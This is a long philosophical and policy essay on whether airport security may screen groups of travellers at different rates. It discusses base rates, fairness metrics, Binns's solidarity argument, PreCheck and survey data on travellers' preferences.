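# Base rates and fairness in airport security screening

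## How passengers are selected for extra checks

Before a flight, airport security checks every passenger for weapons and explosives, usually with a body scanner or metal detector and an X-ray of their bags. A minority also get secondary screening, an extra check such as a search, questioning or a swab for traces of explosive. Airports don't have enough staff to do this to everyone. A government can give extra checks to all groups of travellers at the same rate, or it can check some groups at a higher rate because it predicts that their members are more likely to be a threat. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether checking groups at different rates can be fair, even when the predictions are accurate.

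An officer may have time to search only one of two travellers, neither of whom has done anything odd. If one in fifty of the first traveller's compatriots carries contraband, against one in a hundred of the second's, a search of the first is twice as likely to find something. But the first traveller is still 98 per cent likely to be innocent, and the officer would be choosing them because of what other people from the same country did. Tossing a coin would treat the two alike but would find less contraband over a year of such choices. The computer scientist Reuben Binns argued in 2018 that solidarity may call for equal treatment in such cases even if the groups really do differ.

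### From the booking to the search

Selection begins with the booking, well before the checkpoint. Airlines hold a passenger name record (PNR) for each trip, a file the reservation system creates when someone buys a ticket. According to *Scenario Based Targeting of Travelers* (2017), an audit of Canada's border targeting by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, a PNR usually contains ticketing and baggage details, address, phone numbers, seat and method of payment. Carriers flying to Canada must send the government these records along with passport data, which include date of birth, gender and nationality. A selection rule can therefore use facts about the trip, the person or both.

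A computer then compares the passenger with government watchlists. *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, describes the tiers of the American list. People on the No Fly List may not board. People on the Selectee List or the Expanded Selectee List may board, but only after enhanced screening. To be placed in any of these tiers, a person must be under at least a reasonable suspicion of engaging in terrorism, having done so, or intending to, which includes preparing or aiding it. Mistakes happen when an innocent traveller shares a name or birth date with someone on the list, or when the agencies fail to remove an entry they can no longer justify.

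A score or a rule may still flag passengers who match no list. A score adds up points for features of the booking and flags anyone whose total passes a threshold, while a rule flags anyone who meets all of its conditions. On 25 December 2009, a man on a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit tried to detonate explosives hidden in his underwear. His name was not in the US government's database of known or suspected terrorists. In 2010, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US checkpoints, responded by writing rules based on current intelligence to pick out people whom no agency suspected by name, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019).

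Officers can also choose passengers themselves. The *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency*, by Canada's national security watchdog, NSIRA, describes two methods of selection, one of them entirely manual. An officer picks an inbound flight that looks risky, reads the passenger list and chooses people from it, guided by a personal "mental model" of a risky passenger. The review covered November 2020 to September 2021.

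Selected passengers in the United States have their hand luggage and checked bags examined more closely, sometimes with a pat-down and a chemical swab, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transportation Security* (2025). An alarm from the ordinary scanner can lead to the same checks.

### Five grounds for selecting someone

An officer or a computer can select travellers at random or because of their behaviour, their travel pattern, their membership of a group, or a specific suspicion about them. Selections often combine these. The fairness dispute is about selection by group membership, and by travel pattern to the extent that it acts as a proxy for group membership.

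TSA selects some passengers at random, which, if the draw is truly random, reaches every group at the same rate over time. Travellers do not always realise they were chosen this way. Between December 2021 and September 2023, US citizens, nationals and permanent residents sent the government roughly 20,000 complaints and inquiries about their treatment while travelling. GAO found that only 289 of them (1.5 per cent) concerned the terrorist watchlist, and gave random selection as an example of what led to the others.

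A named suspicion rests on information about one individual, such as a watchlist entry or a witness's description of a culprit, even one that mentions ethnicity. *Racial Profiling and Cumulative Injustice*, by the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen, explains why such a description differs from a profile. Police looking for a mugger whom the victim described as South Asian need not believe that South Asians are especially likely to mug people, and may believe the opposite.

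Officers select some passengers for extra checks because of behaviour they observe at the airport. TSA began testing a programme for this in 2003, and by the 2012 fiscal year it had almost 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports, at a cost of about $200 million a year. Behaviour is in principle a neutral ground for selection, since anyone can act strangely, but officers have to judge what counts as strange. The Congressional Research Service notes that privacy advocates have warned that the programme could turn into racial or ethnic profiling.

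Travel patterns cover route, timing, luggage and payment. Mogensen's example is a passenger who pays cash, checks no bags and makes frequent short trips to cities known as drug sources. Few people feel that extra scrutiny of such a passenger is unjust. But patterns can act as proxies, which are permitted variables, such as itinerary or place of ticket purchase, that correlate with protected ones. A rule about travellers who begin their journey in Lagos and pay in naira does not mention nationality or race, but nearly everyone it selects will be Nigerian.

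Passengers can also be selected by group membership, such as nationality, ethnicity, religion, sex or age. Profiling means selecting people for scrutiny by traits that correlate with threat, and it is racial or ethnic profiling when those traits include race, ethnicity or national origin. On Mogensen's definition, officers who combine race with other descriptors are still profiling by race if they act on an expectation that the group is over-represented among offenders. This holds even if they attribute the over-representation to poverty or past oppression and don't think that race itself inclines anyone to crime.

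These ways of selecting passengers are forms of statistical discrimination, which means treating a person differently because of a generalisation about a group they belong to. The practice is common and often uncontroversial. Insurers charge young men more for car cover, and states deny the vote to everyone under a certain age, even those who are well informed. Philosophers therefore tend to argue about an idealised case, unalloyed profiling, in which the statistics are accurate, the officers are unprejudiced and polite, and the practice reduces crime. Whether any airport has ever come close to that ideal is a separate, empirical question.

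### CAPPS

The Computer Assisted Passenger Prescreening System (CAPPS), an American system of the 1990s, combined several of these grounds. After the crash of TWA Flight 800 in 1996, a White House commission under Vice President Al Gore recommended automated selection of passengers and asked for a civil rights review before the selection began. The Department of Justice (1997) carried out the review, and its report gives the fullest public account of the system's design.

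CAPPS ran on the airlines' reservation computers and used only what passengers had already told the airline about their current trip. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave each factor a score, positive if it weighed against selection and negative if it weighed in favour. The computer added up the scores, and anyone below a cut-off became a "selectee". It also selected a limited number of other passengers at random. The check-in agent could see that a passenger was a selectee, but not the score or whether the selection was random. Neither the airlines nor the government kept the scores. Under the FAA's 1997 plan, selection affected only checked luggage. The airline either examined the bag for explosives or made sure that its owner had boarded before the bag flew.

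The commission wanted to separate the large majority of passengers "about whom we know enough" from a small minority about whom it knew too little, and to spend the available effort on that minority. The system was not meant to spot terrorists, and the Justice Department accepted that probably none of the passengers selected on any given day would have any connection to terrorism.

The department found that CAPPS had no information about a passenger's race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion or gender, and did not use traits directly associated with them, such as name or mode of dress. The system did distinguish to a limited degree between American citizens and people travelling on foreign passports, and the department considered this justified. Citizenship and national origin are different, but they overlap a good deal.

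This finding is decent evidence that nobody designed CAPPS to select by race, but much weaker evidence about whom CAPPS went on to select. The factors were secret, so no outsider could check whether an innocent-looking one worked as a proxy. The department saw the factors, but it reviewed the system before it went into operation. It relied on FAA briefings, a demonstration, and data from a field test by Northwest Airlines, and it recommended a second review after about a year of operation. It expected no unjustified disparity between groups but advised officials to watch for one.

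After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress ordered an improved version, CAPPS II, which would have drawn on a giant database of personal information and given each passenger a colour code for risk. The Washington Times (2004) reported that the Homeland Security Department, citing privacy concerns, had abandoned it after spending $100 million on planning.

### What runs now

The American successor is Secure Flight, through which TSA, instead of the airlines, has vetted all passengers on flights to and from US airports since 2010. It works mainly by matching passengers against lists. A notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official gazette, describes lists of people thought to pose an elevated risk and lists of Known Travelers, who may qualify for lighter screening. Most Known Travelers have applied to PreCheck, a paid programme that had passed 20 million members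 by August 2024. TSA runs a background check on each applicant and, according to a 2026 notice in the Federal Register, gives approved ones a number to enter when they book. Scrutiny can thus also become unequal when some passengers are exempted from it.

TSA had two sets of rules for selecting passengers who were on no watchlist. Silent Partner covered flights into the United States, and Quiet Skies applied 7 per cent of those rules to the same passengers' later domestic and outbound flights. In June 2025 the Homeland Security Secretary, Kristi Noem, closed Quiet Skies. According to The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program*, her department said that the program cost $200 million a year, had never stopped an attack, and had been used to target political opponents. Representative Bennie Thompson called the political charge a lie in the House Homeland Security Committee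 Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (2025). TSA still seems to select passengers by rule, since its December 2025 statement on Secure Flight lists "intelligence-driven rules" beside the watchlists and low-risk lists.

European Union countries follow a 2016 directive on passenger name records. National police units compare each record with databases of wanted or reported people, then with criteria fixed in advance. The European Commission gives the example of a passenger who bought a ticket at the last moment, paid cash, and is flying a route that drug traffickers favour. A person must review every automatic match. The criteria may not use race, ethnic origin, religion, political opinion, trade union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation, but this list does not include nationality, age or sex. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice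 ruled out self-learning systems that change the assessment without human review. Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023) finds the ruling ambiguous about whether machine learning may still help write the criteria.

Canada's border agency openly uses group traits to select travellers. It once gave each air traveller a risk score, then replaced the scores with "scenarios", rules that combine factors such as age, gender, nationality and itinerary. Officers use scenarios to choose whom to examine on arrival, not whom to search before boarding, but the problem of selection is the same. In the year to January 2017 the agency ran 188 national security scenarios on about 29 million arriving air passengers. About 60,000 people matched, roughly one in 480. Officers checked each of them against databases and referred 552 for further examination, according to the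 Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. Every match also automatically sent the traveller's details to US border authorities, even if the officers cleared the traveller. When the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) reviewed the programme in 2020 and 2021, scenarios were still in use, and the data behind them still included age, sex and national or ethnic origin.

### The statistical terms

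Arguments about passenger selection systems depend on a few measures, which are easiest to understand through an invented example. Suppose officers use a profile to pick out possible smugglers among travellers from two groups, and they search everyone selected.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Smugglers | 50 | 30 |
| Travellers selected | 300 | 100 |
| Smugglers among the selected | 36 | 12 |
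| Innocent travellers among the selected | 264 | 88 |
| Smugglers among those not selected | 14 | 18 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has a given trait. Here the trait is the intention to smuggle, and the base rate is 5 per cent in group A and 3 per cent in group B. The selection rate is the share of a group picked for secondary screening, which is 30 per cent for group A and 10 per cent for group B.

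The false positive rate is the share of a group's innocent members whom the profile selects. Searches affect 264 of the 950 innocent travellers in group A (28 per cent) and 88 of the 970 in group B (9 per cent). An innocent traveller is therefore about three times as likely to be searched in group A as in group B.

Positive predictive value starts instead from the people selected. It is the share of them who really are a threat, and here it is 12 per cent in both groups (36 of 300, and 12 of 100). The two measures are easy to confuse, which leads to many bad arguments about profiling. The difference between them is extreme for terrorism, because attackers are so rare that almost everyone any profile selects will be innocent, whatever their group. The Justice Department conceded this about CAPPS.

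A risk score is calibrated if passengers with the same score are equally likely to be a threat, whichever group they belong to. The profile in the table has only two scores, selected and not selected, and it is calibrated on both. In each group, 12 per cent of selected passengers and 2 per cent of unselected passengers (14 of 700 and 18 of 900) are smuggling.

Equal scrutiny, which computer scientists call statistical parity, means selecting the same share of every group. With the same 400 searches, officers would search 200 people from each group. If they still started with the people flagged by the profile, they could expect to catch 38 smugglers instead of 48.

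## Binns's argument for equal scrutiny

By 2018 computer scientists had written several mathematical definitions of fairness, and they knew that some of these could not all hold at once except in contrived cases. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Binns (2018) suggested that political philosophy could help them choose. Binns thought "fairness" in their field was a placeholder for a range of egalitarian ideas, meaning ideas about what people should have equally, and that different uses of prediction might call for different ones. One of the paper's examples, given in a single sentence, is airport security.

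### The sentence and its premises

The sentence comes near the end of a discussion of *Spheres of Justice*, a 1983 book by the political philosopher Michael Walzer. Walzer argues that social life divides into spheres, such as politics and the economy, each with its own standard for who should get what. Applying one sphere's standard in another may be a mistake.

Binns explains the idea by comparing a test for a job with a test for voting. Most people accept that an employer may test applicants, but most would object if the state tested people before letting them vote, even though everyone would have the same opportunity to take the test. Some people would fail because talent and effort are unequal, and Binns suggests that in a democracy the right to vote shouldn't depend on either. With jobs, people tend to care about an equal chance to compete and accept that the best-qualified applicant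 wins.

The same contrast then guides the choice of a fairness measure. Equality of opportunity may suit a model that picks candidates for interview or sets insurance prices. In civil matters we may prefer "more blunt metrics", such as equal outcomes for every group, which Binns also calls "parity of impact". Airport checks might be such a case. Binns's reason is that, for the sake of social solidarity, predictions should not leave any group "over-examined". This would hold "even if there really are differences in base rates". For support Binns cites the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

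1. Different spheres of life have different standards of fairness, so a measure that is right in one may be wrong in another.
2. In the civil sphere, the state should give everyone an equal share of some things, however much people differ in ways that would matter elsewhere. The vote is an example.
3. Airport security checks belong with those things, because examining one group more than another would damage social solidarity.
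4. So airport security should select every group at the same rate, even if base rates differ.

Few people will dispute premise 1, and premise 2 is easy to accept because it covers only "some things", so the argument's plausibility depends almost entirely on premise 3. Binns supports that premise by mentioning solidarity and giving the citation, but doesn't explain what solidarity is or why it should take priority over catching more smugglers or attackers.

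There is also a gap between premise 2 and the conclusion. A democracy gives one vote to each person rather than equal shares of votes to groups, but the conclusion is about the rates at which officers select groups.

### What Binns does not claim

Binns introduces airport checks with "This might be the case", offering them as a plausible example of the general point that a measure that suits one context may not suit another. Binns does not claim that base rates of terrorism or smuggling differ between any groups, estimate how many attacks equal scrutiny would let through, or say how many would be too many. Someone could agree with everything Binns says here and still abandon equal scrutiny if it led to enough deaths.

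The sentence is also only about predictive systems, so it doesn't cover watchlists of named people or searches that follow a scanner alarm. Strictly, it doesn't cover an officer's hunch either, though Binns's reason would apply equally to a hunch.

Earlier in the paper, Binns discusses a different objection to profiling, which is that measures such as harsher border checks on travellers from Muslim-majority countries fail to treat people as individuals. Binns reports the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's reply that every assessment generalises, since even a job test relies on what past scores have predicted about other people. If Schauer is right, the complaint may really be about crude generalisation, and there would be less reason to complain about a border system that used better predictors and troubled fewer innocent tourists.

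The solidarity argument doesn't weaken in this way. Even if officials measured a group's base rate perfectly, the group would still be "over-examined". The argument is therefore one of the few objections that apply to unalloyed profiling, the idealised kind philosophers debate, as well as to clumsy profiling.

### Kilbertus's version

In *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, a doctoral thesis at Cambridge, Kilbertus (2021) retold Binns's three examples of voting, jobs and airports, but changed the airport example. Where Binns had written "even if", Kilbertus wrote that the data "indicate real differences in the base rates", and that some visibly identifiable groups are statistically more likely to attempt a terrorist attack. Kilbertus gave no source for this. Kilbertus added that paying more attention to these groups "can prevent unnecessary deaths".

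Kilbertus then asks whether it is fair to examine such a group more rigorously and leaves the question open. Like Binns, Kilbertus concludes that one can judge a measure of fairness only in its context.

Kilbertus's version is a harder test of a commitment to equality, since it is easy to favour equal scrutiny when nobody mentions the harm it might do. But it turns a supposition into a factual claim, and whether officials know these base rates is a separate and difficult question. A difference in base rates is also not enough to support the point about deaths, because extra searches save lives only if they find or deter attackers whom the ordinary checks would have missed.

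Kilbertus also changed who should receive equal scrutiny. Binns wrote about groups, whereas Kilbertus wrote in the thesis that solidarity may favour spreading scrutiny equally "among all individuals", which is a different policy.

### Three policies that could count as equal

In the first section's terms, Binns's equal scrutiny means the same selection rate for every group. I will call this policy equal group rates, because two other policies could also be called equal scrutiny. With universal checks, an airport gives every passenger the same thorough check, leaving no secondary screening to distribute. With the lottery, it selects passengers for secondary screening at random, giving each the same chance on each flight.

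Universal checks and a lottery that picks 5 per cent of passengers on every flight both treat people equally per journey but very unequally per person. If a consultant flies a hundred times a year and a grandmother flies once, universal checks mean a hundred thorough checks for the consultant and one for the grandmother. Under the lottery, the consultant can expect five searches a year and is almost certain to have at least one, while the grandmother has a one in twenty chance of being searched. This inequality seems acceptable because the consultant also gets the protection a hundred times. Equalising the yearly total would mean searching the consultant a hundredth as often on each flight, and an attacker could then get lighter screening by flying often.

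Equal group rates do not protect the consultant as an individual. Suppose the consultant books late, pays cash and makes short trips with no luggage. A profile could select them on all hundred flights while the selection rate for their nationality stayed equal to everyone else's. The policy allows all the selections to fall on the same few people year after year, as long as the rates are equal across groups.

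Travellers who belong to several groups at once, which means all travellers, make a different kind of trouble. Universal checks and the lottery never need to know who belongs where. Equal group rates do, and somebody has to decide which groups count. Take 400 passengers of two nationalities, half of them men, and suppose officers search 40:

| Searched | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
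| Nationality A | 20 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 20 of 200 |
| Nationality B | 0 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 20 of 200 |
| Both nationalities | 20 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 40 of 400 |

Officers can search 10 per cent of each nationality and 10 per cent of each sex while searching one in five men of nationality A and no men of nationality B. Computer scientists call this fairness gerrymandering. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2020) notes that the obvious remedy, checking every combination of traits, becomes unmanageable as the combinations multiply. Officers would also have to decide which group to use for a passenger with two passports or with parents from two ethnic groups.

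Officials would also need the data. CAPPS, the American system of the 1990s, held no information on passengers' race or religion. This guarded against selecting by race, but it also meant that nobody could have calculated selection rates by race from the system's own records.

Despite these faults, equal group rates have the large advantage of catching more smugglers per search than any other way of making searches equal in some respect, because officers can still use what they know about passengers within each group. In the first section's invented example, 400 searches caught 48 of the 80 smugglers under the profile and 38 under equal group rates. A lottery that selected 400 of the 2,000 travellers would catch about 16. Universal checks could catch all 80, but only with five times the searches.

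Universal checks give everyone the same chance of a search, and a lottery evens out group search rates over time. But a lottery gives everyone the same chance without searching everyone, and group rates can be equal without a lottery. Binns's wording describes only equal group rates, the least demanding of the three policies, while the comparison with voting, if it works, supports universal checks or a lottery.

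### What solidarity asks for

Binns does not define solidarity, but one natural meaning is the sharing of a common burden. Howard (2022), in *Not in CLEAR Conscience*, warmly describes this kind of solidarity in the security line. Everyone loses some time and shows that they mean no harm to the others, people wave at babies, and the most considerate empty their pockets to help things along. Howard sees this as a commitment to everyone's safety, with the "burden distributed to all", and thinks Americans have too few occasions for solidarity to waste this one.

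Universal checks naturally fit this sense of solidarity. A lottery can fit it too, since each passenger accepts the same risk of delay. Equal group rates fit it less well, because they still allow the consultant to be searched every time.

Brusseau (2021), in *Using Edge Cases to Disentangle Fairness and Solidarity in AI Ethics*, gives solidarity another meaning. He follows Aristotle in defining fairness as treating equals equally, and unequals unequally in proportion to their difference. Solidarity means leaving no one behind, and in practice it gives the most help to those who have least. Brusseau's main case is software that looks for skin cancer in photographs and worked better on lighter skin. Lighter-skinned people also get skin cancer more often, so Brusseau concludes that the imbalance was fair because the people at higher risk got the better detection. Under solidarity, the engineers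 would have improved the software for darker skin first, even if that meant finding somewhat fewer cancers overall.

If base rates differ between groups of airport passengers, the groups are unequal in the respect that matters, so Aristotle's formula recommends checking them unequally. Equal scrutiny would then express solidarity but be unfair, which is an uncomfortable result for Binns.

The second half doesn't lead to equal scrutiny either. Brusseau also applies the distinction to COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on how likely they are to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica complained that the program wrongly marked black defendants as risky more often than white ones. Brusseau classes the complaint as solidarity because it would reduce wrongful jailing in the worse-treated group to the other group's level. An airport that copied this would lower the false positive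 rate in the group it searches more. In the smuggling example, officers would cut searches of group A from 300 to about 98 and leave group B alone. They would catch about 24 smugglers instead of 48, with about 200 fewer searches.

It is also unclear who is worst off at an airport. It could be innocent members of a group that officers repeatedly pull aside, or it could equally be the passengers of a plane with a bomb on board, who have much more to lose than anyone in the search area. If it is the passengers, helping the worst off would mean using whatever checks prevent the most deaths, and solidarity would be a reason to use a group profile if it did that.

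The strictest form of solidarity that Brusseau describes comes from the French writer Simone de Beauvoir, who imagined a besieged town without enough food for everyone. The citizens decide to make a suicidal attack together, and none of them eats while others starve. The airport version would search everyone fully or search no one.

So neither the sharing of burdens nor concern for the worst off directly implies that *group* rates should be equal. That conclusion would follow with the added premise that seeing officers treat one group differently damages solidarity in a society of many groups. Binns's phrase "sense of social solidarity" fits this reading. The premise would also explain why groups matter more than individuals, since always searching members of one nationality gives them a shared grievance, while always searching one consultant only annoys that person. But the argument would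 then depend on what people notice and mind, which surveys could help establish.

Brusseau holds that nothing can settle a conflict between fairness and solidarity, because the two respond to different kinds of reason. That seems too strong, because Aristotle's rule that like cases should get like treatment doesn't say which likenesses count. Two innocent travellers from groups with different base rates differ in statistical risk but are equally innocent, so someone who demands equal treatment for them is also appealing to fairness. Binns makes a similar point in the 2020 paper, arguing that the rule tells us very little until someone has decided, on moral grounds, which likenesses matter.

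### Objections and replies

An obvious objection is that searches and votes serve different purposes. A vote is a mark of membership, and equality is central to the purpose of voting. Officers search people to find weapons and contraband, so it makes sense to search where these are most likely to be found, just as an employer tests for the skills a job needs. On this view, airport checks are closer to Binns's job example than to voting.

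A defender of Binns can answer that people also share some useful burdens equally. Courts choose jurors by lot, although some citizens would make better jurors than others. States give everyone a vote, even though this makes the electorate less well informed. A real loss in quality therefore doesn't automatically justify unequal treatment in the civil sphere. These examples show that a civil institution can be useful while treating people equally, but they don't show how much loss is acceptable, and the loss from a bad juror or an ill-informed voter is hard to compare with the loss of an aircraft.

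The voting comparison has another weakness. Binns uses voting as a model of equal treatment, but a minimum voting age is itself statistical discrimination. The best reply is that age is a special case, because everyone who lives long enough moves from the excluded group to the included one, so people are treated equally over a lifetime. People don't age out of a national origin. If this reply works, it supports equal scrutiny across ethnic and national groups but gives young people less protection against profiling.

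Binns's own paper contains a case against equal rates. If men reoffend more than women, a system that forced equal results on the two sexes could keep women in prison longer even though they are less likely to reoffend. Similarly, equal scrutiny at airports means more searches of the safer group. In the smuggling example, it raises the number of innocent travellers whom officers search in group B from 88 to 186. Binns may accept this at airports but worry about it in prisons because a bag search is only a nuisance, while extra years in a cell are a grave wrong to a low-risk prisoner. But if a search is only a nuisance, it is harder to see why unequal searching should be a grave matter, unless more than lost time is at stake.

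Another objection is that equality looks pointless if an airport reaches it only by searching more people. To match the 300 searches in group A, it could search 200 more people in group B whom the profile had not flagged. This would catch about 4 more smugglers and take time from 196 innocent people, without sparing anyone in group A a search.

The reply is that airports have limited staff, so the realistic choice is how to divide a fixed number of searches. With 400 searches, equal scrutiny helps group A, because officers search 176 of its innocent members instead of 264. A rule could also forbid officials from reaching equality by adding searches. Even if an airport did add them, someone might still say that group A had gained, because a search would no longer single out its members. That argument assumes that being singled out is a harm on top of the delay, which defenders of profiling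 may dispute.

Individual travellers are most likely to object that equal scrutiny treats similar people differently. In the smuggling example, officers would search 100 passengers in group B whom the profile did not flag and leave alone 100 in group A whom it did. The chance of smuggling is 12 per cent for those 100 in group A and 2 per cent for those 100 in group B. A passenger in group B could reasonably ask why officers searched them and not the flagged passengers in group A.

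In the 2020 paper, Binns argues that conflicts of this kind usually come from unstated disagreements about why groups differ. For example, if college admissions officials think discrimination caused one group's lower test scores, they can justify equal admission rates. They could also equalize the rates by adding points to individual scores before comparing applicants. If they think the gap reflects free choices, they have no reason to do either. This is another justification for equal rates, based on the injustice behind the statistics and not on solidarity.

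The answer works badly for airports. A college that adjusts scores may be correcting its estimate of an applicant's ability. But if an unjust history had made smuggling more common in one group, that would not make any bag in the group less likely to contain contraband. The flagged passengers in group A would still be six times as likely to be smuggling. A defender of equal scrutiny would do better to tell the passenger in group B that the search is their share of a common burden.

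### PreCheck and the shared burden

American airports already spare some passengers part of that burden. Members of TSA's PreCheck programme keep their shoes, belts and light jackets on and leave laptops and small liquids in their bags. TSA says about 99 per cent of them wait less than ten minutes. Applicants provide fingerprints, documents and a photograph and pay between $76.75 and $85, depending on the enrolment company, for a five-year membership. TSA also says that it screens all travellers and does not guarantee anyone the faster screening. The difference from the ordinary lane has shrunk a little because TSA no longer makes other passengers take off their shoes, as AARP's *Is TSA PreCheck Worth It?* discusses.

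Howard's essay criticizes CLEAR, a private company that in 2022 charged $189 a year to confirm members' identity and walk them to the front of the queue. Howard calls this purchased privilege on display, but does not object to PreCheck, which is public and cheaper and mostly requires people to make an effort in advance.

By the standard of sharing the burden, this is backwards. In *What Money Can't Buy*, Sandel (2013) reports the argument over airlines that sell places at the front of the security queue. Critics say that security is national defence, so all passengers should share the burden equally. The airlines answer that only the wait varies with the price, because every passenger gets the same scan. This is a decent defence of a fast lane like CLEAR, whose members skip the line and then go through the same check as everybody else, but it doesn't apply to PreCheck, whose members get a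 lighter check.

PreCheck has a different defence. Members give the government fingerprints and a history to check, so they carry a burden at a different time and place, and the government judges them on facts about themselves. If officials must treat passengers differently, this is a better basis than nationality. A CityLab article went further and argued that if advance vetting is the best way to keep bombs off planes, it should be free for passengers.

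Membership is unlikely to be spread evenly, however. TSA offers the $85 application only to US citizens and lawful permanent residents, which leaves out most foreign visitors, and the fee and the appointment put off people who seldom fly. Uneven membership can make random checks fall more heavily on one group than another. Suppose there are 500 passengers from each of two groups, and 100 of the first group and 300 of the second have joined a scheme that exempts them from random checks. If officers draw 60 names at random from the remaining 600 passengers, they will pick on average 40 from the first group and 20 from the second. The first group is then checked at a rate of 8 per cent and the second at 4 per cent, even though nobody has been profiled. TSA reduces this disparity by keeping the right to check members too, but the disparity disappears only if members face the same odds as everyone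 else.

### What travellers would give up for equality

If the case for equal scrutiny depends on a sense of solidarity, it matters how strongly travellers feel it. Nguyen, Rosoff and John (2017) tried to put a price on that feeling in *Valuing Equal Protection in Aviation Security Screening*. They recruited 222 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each respondent chose between two imaginary airlines for a holiday flight. One gave every passenger the same thorough check, and the other gave everyone a quick check and then picked some passengers for a second one.

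The researchers told a third of the sample that the second airline picked people at random, a third that it looked for behaviour such as fear or stress, and a third that it went by traits such as age, race, sex or national origin. Over ten rounds they made the equal airline worse by having it charge a higher fee, keep people waiting longer, mistakenly single out more innocent passengers, or let more contraband through. The amount a respondent would put up with before switching was that person's "equity premium".

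Most premiums were small. Gersema (2017), writing for the researchers' university, reports that about half the respondents would pay up to $15, and about half would accept up to two more passengers in every hundred boarding with contraband. About a fifth would make large sacrifices, and a tenth treated equal protection as close to sacred. Among respondents whose alternative was random selection, 60 to 80 per cent would not give up any convenience or wait more than five extra minutes.

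The method of selection mattered most for waiting time. *Study reveals what air travelers will tolerate for non-discriminatory security screening* (Newswise, 2017) reported that respondents would wait about 15 minutes longer to avoid selection by demographic traits, and about 5 minutes longer to avoid random or behavioural selection. The ten-minute difference is the most useful result here because it measures the dislike of selecting people by group, which is what Binns's argument is about. The other five minutes measure a dislike of any system that checks some people more than others.

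The survey is still an imperfect test of that argument. The airline it presented as equal checked every passenger, so the survey did not measure what people would accept in exchange for equal screening rates across groups. The choices were hypothetical, and accepting two more passengers with contraband is not the same as accepting two more with bombs. The researchers found no significant difference between white and non-white respondents, but Runway Girl Network's *Passenger behavior regarding discriminatory screening varies* reports that the sample was 81 per cent white, so only about 40 respondents were non-white. Women's odds of accepting a longer wait for equality were 2.8 times as high as men's.

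Binns suggests that airports may call for stricter equality than commercial life does, but respondents to a June 2004 Gallup poll were more tolerant of profiling at airports than in shops. Gallup asked 2,250 American adults whether racial or ethnic profiling was justified in three settings. Carlson, in *Racial Profiling Seen as Pervasive, Unjust*, reported that 45 per cent thought it justified at airport checkpoints, against 31 per cent for stopping motorists and 25 per cent for questioning shoppers about theft.

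Survey answers also vary greatly with the wording and timing of the question. In January 2010, two weeks after the attempt to bomb a flight to Detroit, 71 per cent told Gallup, in *Americans Back Profiling Air Travelers to Combat Terrorism*, that they favoured more intensive checks on passengers who fitted "the profile of terrorists" by age, ethnicity or gender. That wording presupposes that such a profile exists. When Gabbidon, Penn and colleagues (2009) asked about racial profiling at airports, nearly a quarter of respondents supported it. In a Langer Research poll that asked about the elements of a profile separately, 55 per cent of respondents would include nationality, while 59 per cent opposed using race or religion.

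In the 2004 poll, 46 per cent of white respondents thought profiling at airports was justified, compared with 40 per cent of Hispanic and 32 per cent of black respondents. The margins of error for these groups were six to eight points. Gallup gave no separate figures for Arab or Muslim Americans in either report, though they had more reason than most to expect a search after 2001.

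## What unequal base rates do to measures of fairness

The smuggling example in the first section used base rates of 5 and 3 per cent. Attackers on aircraft are far rarer, which changes how the measures of fairness relate to each other. Suppose members of group A make 10 million trips in a year, members of group B make 90 million, and one trip in each group is an attacker's. The base rate is one in 10 million for group A and one in 90 million for group B. Officers have time for one million secondary checks, choose passengers at random within each group, and always detect an attacker they check.

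Under equal scrutiny, officers check 1 per cent of each group, or 100,000 trips in group A and 900,000 in group B. They expect 0.02 detections a year, or one every 50 years. If they instead split the checks evenly, at 500,000 per group, they check 5 per cent of group A and 0.56 per cent of group B, and expect about 0.056 detections a year, or one every 18 years. The even split is only an example, and some other divisions would catch more.

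| | Equal scrutiny: group A | Equal scrutiny: group B | Even split: group A | Even split: group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 100,000 | 900,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Selection rate | 1% | 1% | 5% | 0.56% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% | 5% | 0.56% |
| False negative rate (share of attackers missed) | 99% | 99% | 95% | 99.44% |
| Positive predictive value | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 90 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 90 million |
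| Expected detections | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0056 |

Officers pick at random within each group, so an innocent traveller and an attacker from the same group are equally likely to be checked. Each group's false positive rate therefore equals its selection rate. Its positive predictive value equals its base rate, however many checks the group gets.

Under the even split, officers are nine times as likely to check an innocent member of group A as an innocent member of group B. Under equal scrutiny that gap disappears, but a check in group B is still only a ninth as likely to find an attacker as a check in group A.

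### Why the measures conflict

Officers with a useful profile would do better than chance, but they still could not make every measure equal across groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed why with a formula linking the base rate (p), the positive predictive value (PPV), the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR).

A group of N travellers contains pN attackers, and the checks catch (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For every attacker they catch, officers also check (1 − PPV)/PPV innocent people. Multiplying the two gives the number of innocent people checked. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N innocent people in the group gives the false positive rate:

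FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A in the smuggling example, the false positive rate is 0.05/0.95 × 0.88/0.12 × 0.72, or 28 per cent, which matches the 264 searches among 950 innocent travellers.

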